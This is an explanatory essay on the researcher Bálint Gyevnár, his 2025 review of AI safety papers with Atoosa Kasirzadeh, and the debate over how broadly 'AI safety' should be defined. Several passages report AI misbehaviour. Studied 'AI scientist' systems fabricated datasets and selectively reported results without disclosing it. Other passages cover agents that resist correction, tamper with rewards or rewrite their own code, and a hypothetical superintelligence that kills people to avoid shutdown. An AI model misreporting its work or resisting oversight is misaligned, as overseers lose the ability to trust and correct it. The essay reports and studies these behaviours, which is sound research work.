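# Bálint Gyevnár and the case for a broader AI safety

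## Bálint Gyevnár's career and the dispute he entered

Bálint Gyevnár is a Hungarian artificial intelligence researcher who works on explaining the decisions of AI systems and, more recently, on how AI affects the integrity of science. He studied at the University of Edinburgh and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. With the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh he wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 research papers. They claim that AI safety research covers far more than the danger of advanced AI destroying humanity, and that much of it deals with practical faults in present systems. They also think that presenting the field as an effort to prevent human extinction could shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

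Part of the disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. On the broad view, AI safety means preventing any harm from AI systems, present or future, large or small. This includes harm from a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and from a future system that escapes human control. On the catastrophe-centred view, AI safety is chiefly about preventing existential or other catastrophic harm from advanced AI. An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, such as unfairness, loss of privacy and lack of accountability.

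Roytburg (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Roytburg describes safety research as centred on scaled-up intelligence, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and ethics research as focused on present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies build their products. Although Roytburg wants to bring the fields together, this description of safety is close to the catastrophe-centred view. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh object to defining safety this way.

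### Edinburgh and explainable AI

Gyevnár came to Edinburgh in 2016 and took a Master of Informatics, a degree that combines undergraduate and master's study, with an exchange year at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to his CV, he was a research intern at FiveAI, a self-driving car company, from May to October 2020. There he helped develop software that works out where other vehicles are trying to go and plans the car's route accordingly, in a way a person can follow. The team presented it at a robotics conference in 2021. In AIhub's *Interview with Bálint Gyevnár* (2024), he said that the internship, which he did remotely because of the pandemic, helped him decide to do a doctorate. He said he had liked being able to disagree openly with his supervisor.

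He started the doctorate in September 2021 at the University of Edinburgh's training centre for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. His three supervisors came from different fields. Stefano Albrecht works on multi-agent systems, in which several decision-makers act in the same environment, and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Chris Lucas is a cognitive scientist who studies how people explain things. Shay Cohen works on language processing. The university now lists him as Dr Balint Gyevnar.

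Explainable AI connected the three. Its methods let people understand why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Gyevnár wanted explanations for people with no background in AI, such as a passenger wondering why the car just changed lanes. His reasons had to do with safety from the start. He told AIhub that without some understanding of how a system decides, it is "close to impossible to find out what has gone wrong" when a decision turns out badly, and that this affects how anyone can judge whether the system is safe. In a summary of his doctoral work, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (2024), he put the complaint in more political terms, arguing that systems whose workings nobody can inspect erode people's ability to oversee and contest decisions. He also wrote with a legal scholar about what explainable AI researchers could learn from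 the European Union's AI law.

Gyevnár came to AI safety through the ordinary failures of autonomous vehicles already on the road. His doctoral research is AI safety research on the broad view, but on the catastrophe-centred view it is at the edge of the field or outside it, so he has a stake in which view is right. This does not count against the evidence he and Kasirzadeh collected for the review, but it is a reason to look closely at how they decided which papers to include.

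### Kasirzadeh and the study of research

Kasirzadeh is an assistant professor of philosophy and of software and societal systems at Carnegie Mellon. In *When Machines Learn to Imitate Science*, Schmidt Sciences describes her as a philosopher, mathematician and systems engineer. The foundation supports her through its AI2050 fellowships and paid for her part of the review. By 2026 she also listed Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, as an affiliation.

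Gyevnár became Kasirzadeh's research assistant in July 2023, while a doctoral student at Edinburgh. His CV describes the job as content analysis, which involved assembling large collections of papers, sorting them by topic, and using language-processing tools to find patterns in them. This work was different from writing software for cars, and it led to the review. He and Kasirzadeh marked themselves as equal contributors to the review, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2025.

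Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began a larger project in July 2024, at first with the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor as well. The resulting paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compares 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics.

### AI and scientific integrity

Gyevnár belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Complex Social Dynamics, which builds mathematical and computational models of social systems. In *Carnegie Mellon University Launches Institute for Complex Social Dynamics*, Johndrow named scientific practice among the institute's first subjects, along with social media and criminal organisations. On his Bluesky profile (2025), Gyevnár calls his topic the "metascience of AI". Metascience is research on how research works.

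Kasirzadeh had already begun on this with Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at the same university. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two "AI scientist" systems, programs that carry a research project from hypothesis to finished paper without human help. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data, and looked for signs of bad method. Neither system looked at the test data while developing its solution. But both sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without reporting this in the paper. Both also tended to choose which experiments to report based on test scores, which makes results look better than they are.

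Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit the papers for such flaws. The model classified 51% of cases correctly, close to chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

Gyevnár's contribution extends the same worry to human authors. Anyone can now generate a polished manuscript and submit it without understanding it, so a name on a paper is weaker evidence of expertise than it was. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026) proposes that authors sit a supervised exam on their own papers. Gyevnár and Justin Payan are joint first authors, and Kasirzadeh and Shah are the other two authors. The name combines the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, with CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

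The exam is meant to measure what the four call "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own part of a paper. This is weaker than proof of authorship because, as Payan and colleagues acknowledge, someone can have the capacity and never have used it. The exam still allows legitimate help from AI, for instance with English prose, because it doesn't test who typed the sentences.

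In the prototype a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the manuscript and the author's account of their contribution, and writes eight questions, two of each kind:

- Planted error: choose which of several versions of a detailed claim matches the paper.
- Unstated rationale: explain a choice of method that the paper does not justify.
- Background knowledge: explain a concept that the paper takes for granted, and why it matters there.
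- Failure mode: name a realistic condition under which the method or finding would break down, and explain how.

Thirty-one researchers each took two such exams in person, one on a paper of their own and one on an unfamiliar paper that the team chose, with 15 minutes to answer each. The automatic scores separated the two kinds of exam with an AUC of 0.90, which means that a randomly picked own-paper exam would score higher than a randomly picked unfamiliar-paper exam about nine times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

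That is a good result for a first attempt, but the comparison favors the exam. The exam is meant to catch people who submit AI-written papers they do not understand, but the study tested honest researchers on a stranger's paper instead. A real offender would know the exam was coming and could spend a week studying the manuscript. Payan and colleagues welcome such preparation because they think studying one's paper is good. If so, the exam works better as an incentive to read what one submits than as a way to detect who wrote it.

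They also found no statistically significant difference between scores on unfamiliar papers inside a participant's field and outside it. But with 31 people spread over the two conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so general expertise may still help people to pass.

In interviews afterwards, participants thought that probing questions about minor details were more telling than questions about a paper's overall motivation. Some began to doubt their own expertise when the automatic grader disagreed with them. Most supported using the exam in some form, but they differed on whether it should lead to rejection, a badge, or tiered screening of submissions. Many wanted human oversight and a way to appeal. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a poor result by itself as proof of misconduct, because a genuine author may fail on questions outside their role. An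 expert who had no part in the paper may also pass, and the exam cannot expose fabricated data, because an author can know a paper well and still have fabricated its data.

### The dispute up to 2023

When Gyevnár went to work for Kasirzadeh in the summer of 2023, the quarrel over what AI safety meant was unusually public. The term had sounded more technical in 2016, when Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of ways in which a badly designed learning system might cause accidents. Their running example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, cover up a mess to collect its reward for a clean room, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. The other problems on the list were how to supervise a robot when checking its work takes a lot of effort, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings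 unlike those it trained in. Amodei and his colleagues chose problems that researchers could study with existing methods, whatever they believed about superintelligent machines.

People worried about existential risk had also been using the term "AI safety" for years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh link that concern to three overlapping movements: rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good; and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Many engineers who worked on reliable AI belonged to none of these movements.

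In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newspapers around the world carried the statement, and many readers first encountered the phrase "AI safety" in the name of an organisation warning about extinction.

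The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, replied in the journal *Science* that July with "AI safety on whose terms?" They objected that researchers could not answer the important questions through the prevailing technical agenda, because harm depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the system itself. They wanted to keep AI safety but change who set its terms, and they called for a "sociotechnical" approach that studies systems, people and institutions together.

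Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of large language models, did not want to help reconcile AI safety with AI ethics. Journalists had been asking her about a "schism" between the two fields. In a 2023 essay, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", she rejected the word because a schism divides people who once belonged together. She argued that research on the harms automated systems do to people had its own history and had never been part of the concern about runaway machines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite her essay as an example of researchers questioning whether the AI safety community contributes anything of its own, and they describe the atmosphere of the time as "divisive and sometimes unhealthy".

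Their position is closer to that of Lazar and Nelson, because they too want to widen AI safety and keep the name. It depends on the premise that public discussion had narrowed to existential risk. They support this with a few citations, including the extinction statement, a website for AI safety training and the Wikipedia article on AI safety as it stood in January 2024. These examples make the premise believable, but the two authors did not measure public discussion as they measured the research. They closed their database searches on 1 November 2023, the day the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

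## The 2025 review of 383 papers: how it was done and what it found

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to know whether published research matches the common view of AI safety as the prevention of human extinction. They think this view puts off some researchers, misleads the public and makes sceptics resist safety measures. They asked which risks researchers address over the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and which remedies those researchers propose, counting design principles and governance recommendations as well as technical methods.

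They answered with a systematic literature review, a survey of research in which the search terms and selection rules are fixed in advance so that others can repeat it.

### Search, selection and coding

The two authors searched Web of Science and Scopus, databases that cover mainly peer-reviewed work in many disciplines. A paper had to match three groups of terms in its title, abstract or keywords:

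- a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "frontier AI" or "reinforcement learning"
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "model" for development, "data" or "train" for deployment, "online" for operation, and "delete" for removal

The third group can't have filtered out much, because nearly all abstracts on machine learning contain "model", "data", "system" or "train". In practice, whether a paper counted as safety research depended on the second group.

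Databases miss influential work that never went through peer review, so they added snowball sampling, which means following citations from a set of starting papers, in this case 11, to find more. These 11 included "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as well as a paper from 2000 on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour and a survey of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

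Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from the databases after removing duplicates, and 117 from snowball sampling. They screened titles and abstracts first, then read the remaining papers in full. At both stages they excluded any paper that was not mainly about AI, whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI algorithms, or whose results applied only to one narrow field of use. They kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

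The figure of 2,666 is surprisingly low for such loose search terms. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* tables, authors at American organisations appear on 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles. Authors at Carnegie Mellon alone appear on 646. The Observatory may define AI safety differently, but "machine learning" together with "robust" should still match a great many papers, and the review's methods section lists no further restriction that would explain the gap. Repeating the search might produce a very different set of papers. The selected papers can be inspected, however, because the authors have released the dataset.

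For each paper they recorded the year, the authors' affiliations and the number of citations. They then added their own keywords to the paper's existing ones, merged and refined the keywords as they went, and used them to sort the papers by risk and by method. They concede that this introduces some bias from the person doing the sorting, but think the effect is minimal with 383 papers. A large sample does help with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a consistent habit of reading borderline papers one way.

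### Four clusters of terms

Before sorting the papers by risk, the two authors used a program called VOSViewer to map which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. The map had four clusters:

- The largest contains words about people and society, such as trust, accountability, health and law.
- A second concerns safe reinforcement learning, where the aim is to keep an agent within set limits while it learns in an uncertain environment.
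- A third covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and deals mostly with accuracy on noisy or unusual data.
- The smaller fourth cluster is about adversarial attacks, inputs that someone has deliberately altered to fool a system, and defences against them.

The map's labels include "pharmacovigilance", "food safety", "smart grid" and "covid", and a term had to occur at least ten times to appear. These labels are hard to reconcile with the rule against narrow fields of use, which should have excluded most papers on drug monitoring or food safety. The authors say they mapped the selected papers, but the labels look more like those of the larger pool before screening. If so, the clusters describe all the papers the search found and are weaker evidence about the final 383.

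### Eight types of risk

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their risk types on a scheme from DeepMind's safety team. A paper could address more than one type, and they assigned 475 risk labels across the 383 papers. The percentages in their February 2025 preprint are shares of those labels. For example, noise and outliers account for 23.2% of labels but about 29% of papers.

| Risk type | Plain example | Papers | Share of labels |
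|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | An image classifier learns from wrongly labelled photos and fails on blurred ones | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a neural network reached a decision, so a fault goes unnoticed | 72 | 15.2% |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system is supposed to do | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent pursues a goal that differs from what people wanted | 57 | 12.0% |
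| Unsafe exploration | A robot learning by trial and error tries a movement that injures someone | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters an image slightly and the system misreads it | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training and the system does not adapt | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or rewrites its own code | 20 | 4.2% |

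The papers closest to the catastrophe-centred view are mostly in the last row. They include work on corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off, and mathematical arguments about agents that modify themselves. The last row also has the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. The authors cite three as examples, all by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about how to contain a superintelligent system.

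But 20 is not a count of papers on existential risk. Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its reward signal instead of doing its task, appears under both undesirable behaviour and lack of control enforcement. The second heading also covers the worry that training could produce a system with goals of its own. Together the two headings have 77 labels, though much of this work has nothing to do with extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, but gave no number.

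A bigger problem with using the table to measure what researchers worry about is that its labels describe the technical problem in a paper, not the author's reason for working on it. Dan Hendrycks, for example, is the first author of the two highly cited papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh picked to represent noise and outliers. He also runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. A researcher may study how image classifiers handle blur because of self-driving cars, superintelligence, or both. The table therefore gives little reason to think that few safety researchers have catastrophe in mind, though it is good evidence that their work covers many technical problems.

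The preprint also charts growth over time, with counts rising from 10 in 2017 to 41 in 2019 and 117 in the first ten months of 2023. These are captioned as publications, but they add up to 441, more than the 383 papers in the review, so they must be counts of risk labels. The authors suggest that the spread of deep learning explains part of the rise.

### Theory, experiments and types of method

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began their analysis of remedies by separating theoretical papers from applied ones. They called a paper theoretical if its main conclusions rest on proofs, philosophical argument, literature review or an untested framework, and applied if they rest on data. Their chart shows 64 theoretical papers, 15 of which include a concrete algorithm, and 127 applied papers, 102 of which include one. Theorists mostly offered general frameworks, while applied researchers mostly built something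 and tested it, often without the guarantees of a proof.

These numbers add up to 191, half the papers in the review, and the authors do not explain what happened to the other half. Their second breakdown does cover all 383:

| Type of work | What it includes | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied algorithm | Classifiers that tolerate noise, machine unlearning | 115 | 30.0% |
| Simulated agents | Safer reinforcement learning, tested in simulation | 86 | 22.5% |
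| Analysis framework | Benchmarks, datasets, ways to verify safety | 48 | 12.5% |
| Theoretical algorithm | Algorithms with proofs, for instance a limit on error | 34 | 8.9% |
| Theoretical framework | Formal accounts of loosely defined ideas | 24 | 6.3% |
| Design framework | Procedures for working out safety requirements | 21 | 5.5% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Tracing the internal causes of a model's output | 21 | 5.5% |
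| Philosophical | Value alignment, responsibility, legal personhood of AI | 15 | 3.9% |
| Literature review | Surveys of established or emerging problems | 12 | 3.1% |
| Real-world testing | Trials with physical robots | 7 | 1.8% |

Kasirzadeh later said that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete remedies. Both breakdowns support this, because applied papers make up 66% of the 191, and algorithms, simulated agents and real-world tests together make up 63% of the 383. The preprint calls literature reviews "a substantial portion" of the research, although there are only 12.

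The authors classify older explanation methods, including one of Gyevnár's own, as mechanistic interpretability. They also noticed that earlier researchers working on simulated agents mostly wanted to solve technical problems in reinforcement learning, while more recent ones say openly that they want to align an agent's rewards with human goals.

### The comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear power

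Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think these results place AI safety in a long tradition of engineering work. People who build aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have had to develop safety practices for each new technology. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare research on noisy data to reliability engineering in aviation and nuclear power, and concern for users and the public to patient safety in medicine. They also compare limits on a learning agent to control theory, the mathematics of keeping physical systems stable, and simulated training to flight simulators.

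Kasirzadeh drew practical lessons from three principles that she said the older fields share: building in backups so that one fault does not bring down the whole system, monitoring continuously, and combining technical standards with rules that change as evidence comes in. She also answered the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence. She argued that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This is persuasive for failures that people survive and can study, but someone on the catastrophe-centred view would reply that the failure they fear most would leave nobody to revise the rules.

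The historical claim has some direct support, because a few of the papers borrow openly from older fields. Some adapt the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and one adapts safety integrity levels, a grading scheme from industrial safety. Most of the comparison, however, rests on similar subject matter. A researcher can make a classifier more tolerant of noise without reading anything about aviation, and the authors did not check whether AI researchers cite older safety work or trained in it.

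The methods table also fits the comparison less well than they suggest. Aviation safety depends heavily on tests and incident reports from real operation, yet only seven of the 383 papers are about real-world testing. The authors acknowledge that such work is limited. Modern safety engineers also look beyond the device to the organisations that make and run it. *An end to end view of AI safety*, by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity, does this by treating safety as something that emerges across the whole AI supply chain. Most of the papers in the review have a much narrower subject, either an algorithm or a simulated agent.

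### Problems with the search terms

Noise and outliers may have come first partly because of the word "robust". In AI safety, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately manipulated. But statisticians had long used "robust" for any method whose results a few extreme values do not distort, so a search for the word brings in a lot of ordinary work on messy data. One paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite under this heading, from the *Journal of Process Control*, deals with prediction from data that contain outliers.

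The word "safe" has a similar problem. Semi-supervised learning trains a program on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and specialists call a method safe if the unlabelled examples do not make the program less accurate. This meaning has little to do with harm to anyone, yet the review cites at least three papers on safe semi-supervised learning.

The second exclusion rule should have removed papers without a safety motive. The rule is sensible, but a paper could easily satisfy it with a sentence in its introduction, and the authors do not report how many papers it removed. Even without all 110 labels for noise and outliers, 365 labels would remain, spread over seven other types of risk, with no type above 72. So the finding that safety research is varied doesn't depend on the word "robust", although the ranking of the types might.

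The search terms also omit "existential", "catastrophic" and "extinction", so a paper about AI and human survival could be included only if it also used a word such as "safety" or "alignment", or if another paper cited it. The same goes for "fairness", "bias" and "privacy", so much of AI ethics is missing.

Any such search needs a prior idea of what AI safety is, and according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a broad field partly because they chose search terms that suit the broad view. Searching for "superintelligence" and "loss of control" would have produced a narrower one. The review is therefore weak evidence about what "AI safety" ought to mean, but stronger evidence against the claim that researchers have done little about the safety of ordinary systems.

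### Forums, preprints and the 2023 cut-off

Much research on existential risk appears first as preprints or as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The review leaves out the forums and most preprints, so it was likely to find little of this work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this but defend peer review as a standard of quality. They write that snowball sampling only partly makes up for the missing preprints and that a truly comprehensive analysis would include the forums. They describe the review as a snapshot of the field on the day they closed the search.

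That day came less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and most safety research on current language models is more recent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly filled both gaps in their 2026 comparison of AI safety with AI ethics. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 more, published or posted up to July 2025, from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations included Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still left out blog posts, because these usually lack the standard publication details the analysis needed.

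In the larger collection, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common type of risk. New topics also appeared. For example, 39 papers addressed language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. The papers still covered a variety of risks. Among risks in particular fields, 154 papers dealt with robots and other AI systems acting in the physical world, compared with 40 on cyberattacks, 21 on the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and 20 on political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups.

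The two rankings aren't strictly comparable. The authors had dropped the category "undesirable behaviour" and added one for risks in particular fields. One author did all the labelling, this time from titles and abstracts alone, although they shuffled the papers and the list of categories to reduce bias. Still, the change at the top is a reason not to give much weight to the order in the 2025 review, which depends a good deal on where the authors searched for papers.

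### Counting papers and setting priorities

The 2025 review gives every paper the same weight, so a paper on an obscure method for classifying uncertain data counts as much as the 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which became a basis for ChatGPT. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected citation numbers but used them to choose examples, not to weight the results.

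Even a perfect count would not settle how much effort each risk deserves, which depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much another researcher could do about it. A finding that only 20 of 383 papers deal with agents that resist correction is equally compatible with the problem being marginal and with it being badly neglected. The authors partly accept this. They write that their findings do not remove the need for further work on existential risk, and they describe the review as a first step in understanding a complex practice.

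## The argument over how wide AI safety should be

Besides counting papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field covers, and turn people who doubt forecasts of catastrophe against safety measures.

All three are predictions about how people react to a description of the field, and the review has no data on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect a wider description to bring in more people and funding, and they hope newcomers will take a fresh look at existential risk. They do not mean to diminish concerns about existential risk, and their argument does not depend on extinction being unlikely.

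### Kasirzadeh on policy and on two kinds of existential risk

In May 2025 Kasirzadeh put the case to policymakers in an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. She wants lawmakers to write rules about faults that inspectors can observe, so that they need not decide whether superintelligence is coming. Companies would then have measurable standards to meet instead of making speculative pledges. People who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. She makes four proposals:

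- compulsory robustness tests, model documentation and secure data handling wherever AI affects people's safety or rights
- a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation
- "safety science courts", interdisciplinary bodies that audit models and check claims about them
- investment in open-source tools for overseeing AI systems

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. She accepts that focus has value, but thinks it backfires when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust in AI governance. She suggests that visible short-term successes could help sustain spending on long-term risks. She offers no evidence for either effect. She goes further than the review when she writes that extinction from superintelligent AI should be neither the only nor the most urgent reason for AI policy.

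She does take existential risk seriously. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The standard example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills people because they might switch it off or because it can turn their bodies into paperclips. An accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. These weaken institutions and economies until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

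If accumulative risk is real, reducing disinformation may also reduce existential risk, which makes AI ethics and AI safety hard to separate. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses this idea to dispute the view that safety researchers should work only on existential risks because the stakes there are highest. It argues that declining shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could polarise societies and eventually lead to catastrophe.

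But the idea needs strong evidence. Societies have recovered from propaganda, depressions and political breakdown, so one has to show both that AI makes such things worse and that the damage becomes irreversible at some point. Kasirzadeh leaves the assessment of such thresholds to other work. Someone who holds the catastrophe-centred view could also accept accumulative risk and still rank research on bias by how much it helps to prevent a collapse, which may be very little.

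### How safety and ethics researchers treat each other

For their 2026 comparison of the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set 1,780 safety papers beside 1,775 ethics papers, which were everything published at the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. They describe four ways in which researchers can deal with the other field:

- Radical confrontation: trying to discredit it.
- Disengagement: refusing to engage with the disagreement.
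- Compartmentalised coexistence: acknowledging the other field while pursuing a separate agenda.
- Critical bridging: working on shared problems while being open about disagreements.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and gave each two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it integrates the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

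| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The overall disengagement figure, 95.4%, sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on blurred images counts as disengaged just because it doesn't discuss fairness, even though fairness isn't relevant to its topic.

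The sizes of the three small groups are also uncertain. The two researchers checked all 172 papers that the model first placed in these groups, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 others. Even if they had found no mistakes among those 100, the error rate among the others could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 misplaced papers. The three groups contain only 163 papers in total. The researchers' agreement with the model was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

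Even so, ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing. Safety papers mention AI ethics more often (40%) than ethics papers mention AI safety (25%), but the safety papers' mentions are mostly in passing.

When the fields meet, it is usually over values. Of the bridging papers, 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with learning human preferences, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. This is a problem for the hope that a broad AI safety will bring people together. The 2025 review found a varied field made up mostly of technical work, but this technical work hardly ever connects with AI ethics.

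Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more bridging, but only of research problems. They leave the question of whether the communities and their philosophies can be reconciled to sociologists and anthropologists. They suggest five places to start:

- working out what safety tests and benchmarks can really establish
- studying how safeguards interfere with one another, since methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups
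- weighing the misuse of openly available models against the concentration of power in a few companies
- finding out whether AI systems that are safe individually are safe together, on which they found only six papers that engage with both fields
- giving the public some oversight of the race between developers

They allow that confrontation or disengagement may suit some situations better than bridging. They also acknowledge that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics, which they did not study, may be the main drivers of confrontation. If money is the cause, a list of shared problems will do little to end the conflict.

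### A philosophical defence of the broad view

Most of the other writers in this debate were not answering Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion in *What Is AI Safety?*, but do not mention the review in their main text. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They know that many people use the term more narrowly, but they are looking for the best definition, which they think should explain what established safety research has in common and help reduce harm.

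On the first point, they note that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. A definition based on catastrophe would separate these problems even though they have the same cause.

On the second point, they imagine one research community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and another that considers only catastrophic harm. They think the first would do better because it rules nothing out in advance. If preventing catastrophe really is the most valuable work, the first community will also rank it first, although they suspect it won't. But this argument assumes that a community with a broad definition would rank projects by the harm they prevent. Real funders and conference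 committees also follow fashion and commercial interest, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini have no evidence that a broader label would improve their choices.

They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power do not use engineering methods. They think traditional safety engineering deals with nothing like the harms that autonomous AI agents could do. Kasirzadeh comes close to the position they reject when she calls AI safety the newest chapter in systems safety, although the review did count philosophical papers as safety research.

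Their definition of AI safety still excludes part of AI ethics. Research on whether an institution has the right to exercise power through algorithms, or on justice for people already harmed, does not mainly aim to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini nevertheless want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences.

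### Extinction as a separate problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long held the catastrophe-centred view. In a passage quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, it warns that an AI system whose objectives do not fully capture what people want will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with what they want. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

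On this view, the danger differs from others in kind as well as size. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. A method for handling noisy data may be useful and still do nothing about a system that resists being switched off. If work on both problems counts as AI safety, a company could report a large safety budget while spending almost nothing on the second. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry instead that a narrow definition could let companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

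Separate names might satisfy both sides. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "existential safety" and openly sets aside many other safety and social issues, but it does not argue that existential safety should override them. It also expects fruitful collaboration, because many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could then keep "AI safety" for the whole field, and people who worry about extinction could set their own priorities within it.

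Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. But their case is weaker here. Cancer researchers have their own name, journals and funders, and this does not stop other doctors from treating other diseases.

### Critics who reject the existential-risk framing

Some AI ethics scholars object to the framing itself. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite confrontational papers, including one from 2022 which argues that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That argument has weakened somewhat as the systems have improved.

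Others object on grounds of global justice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North promote the existential-risk framing in a way that draws money into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries and overlooks people who are suffering now. It mainly questions whether existential risk should come first, and does not dismiss that risk altogether.

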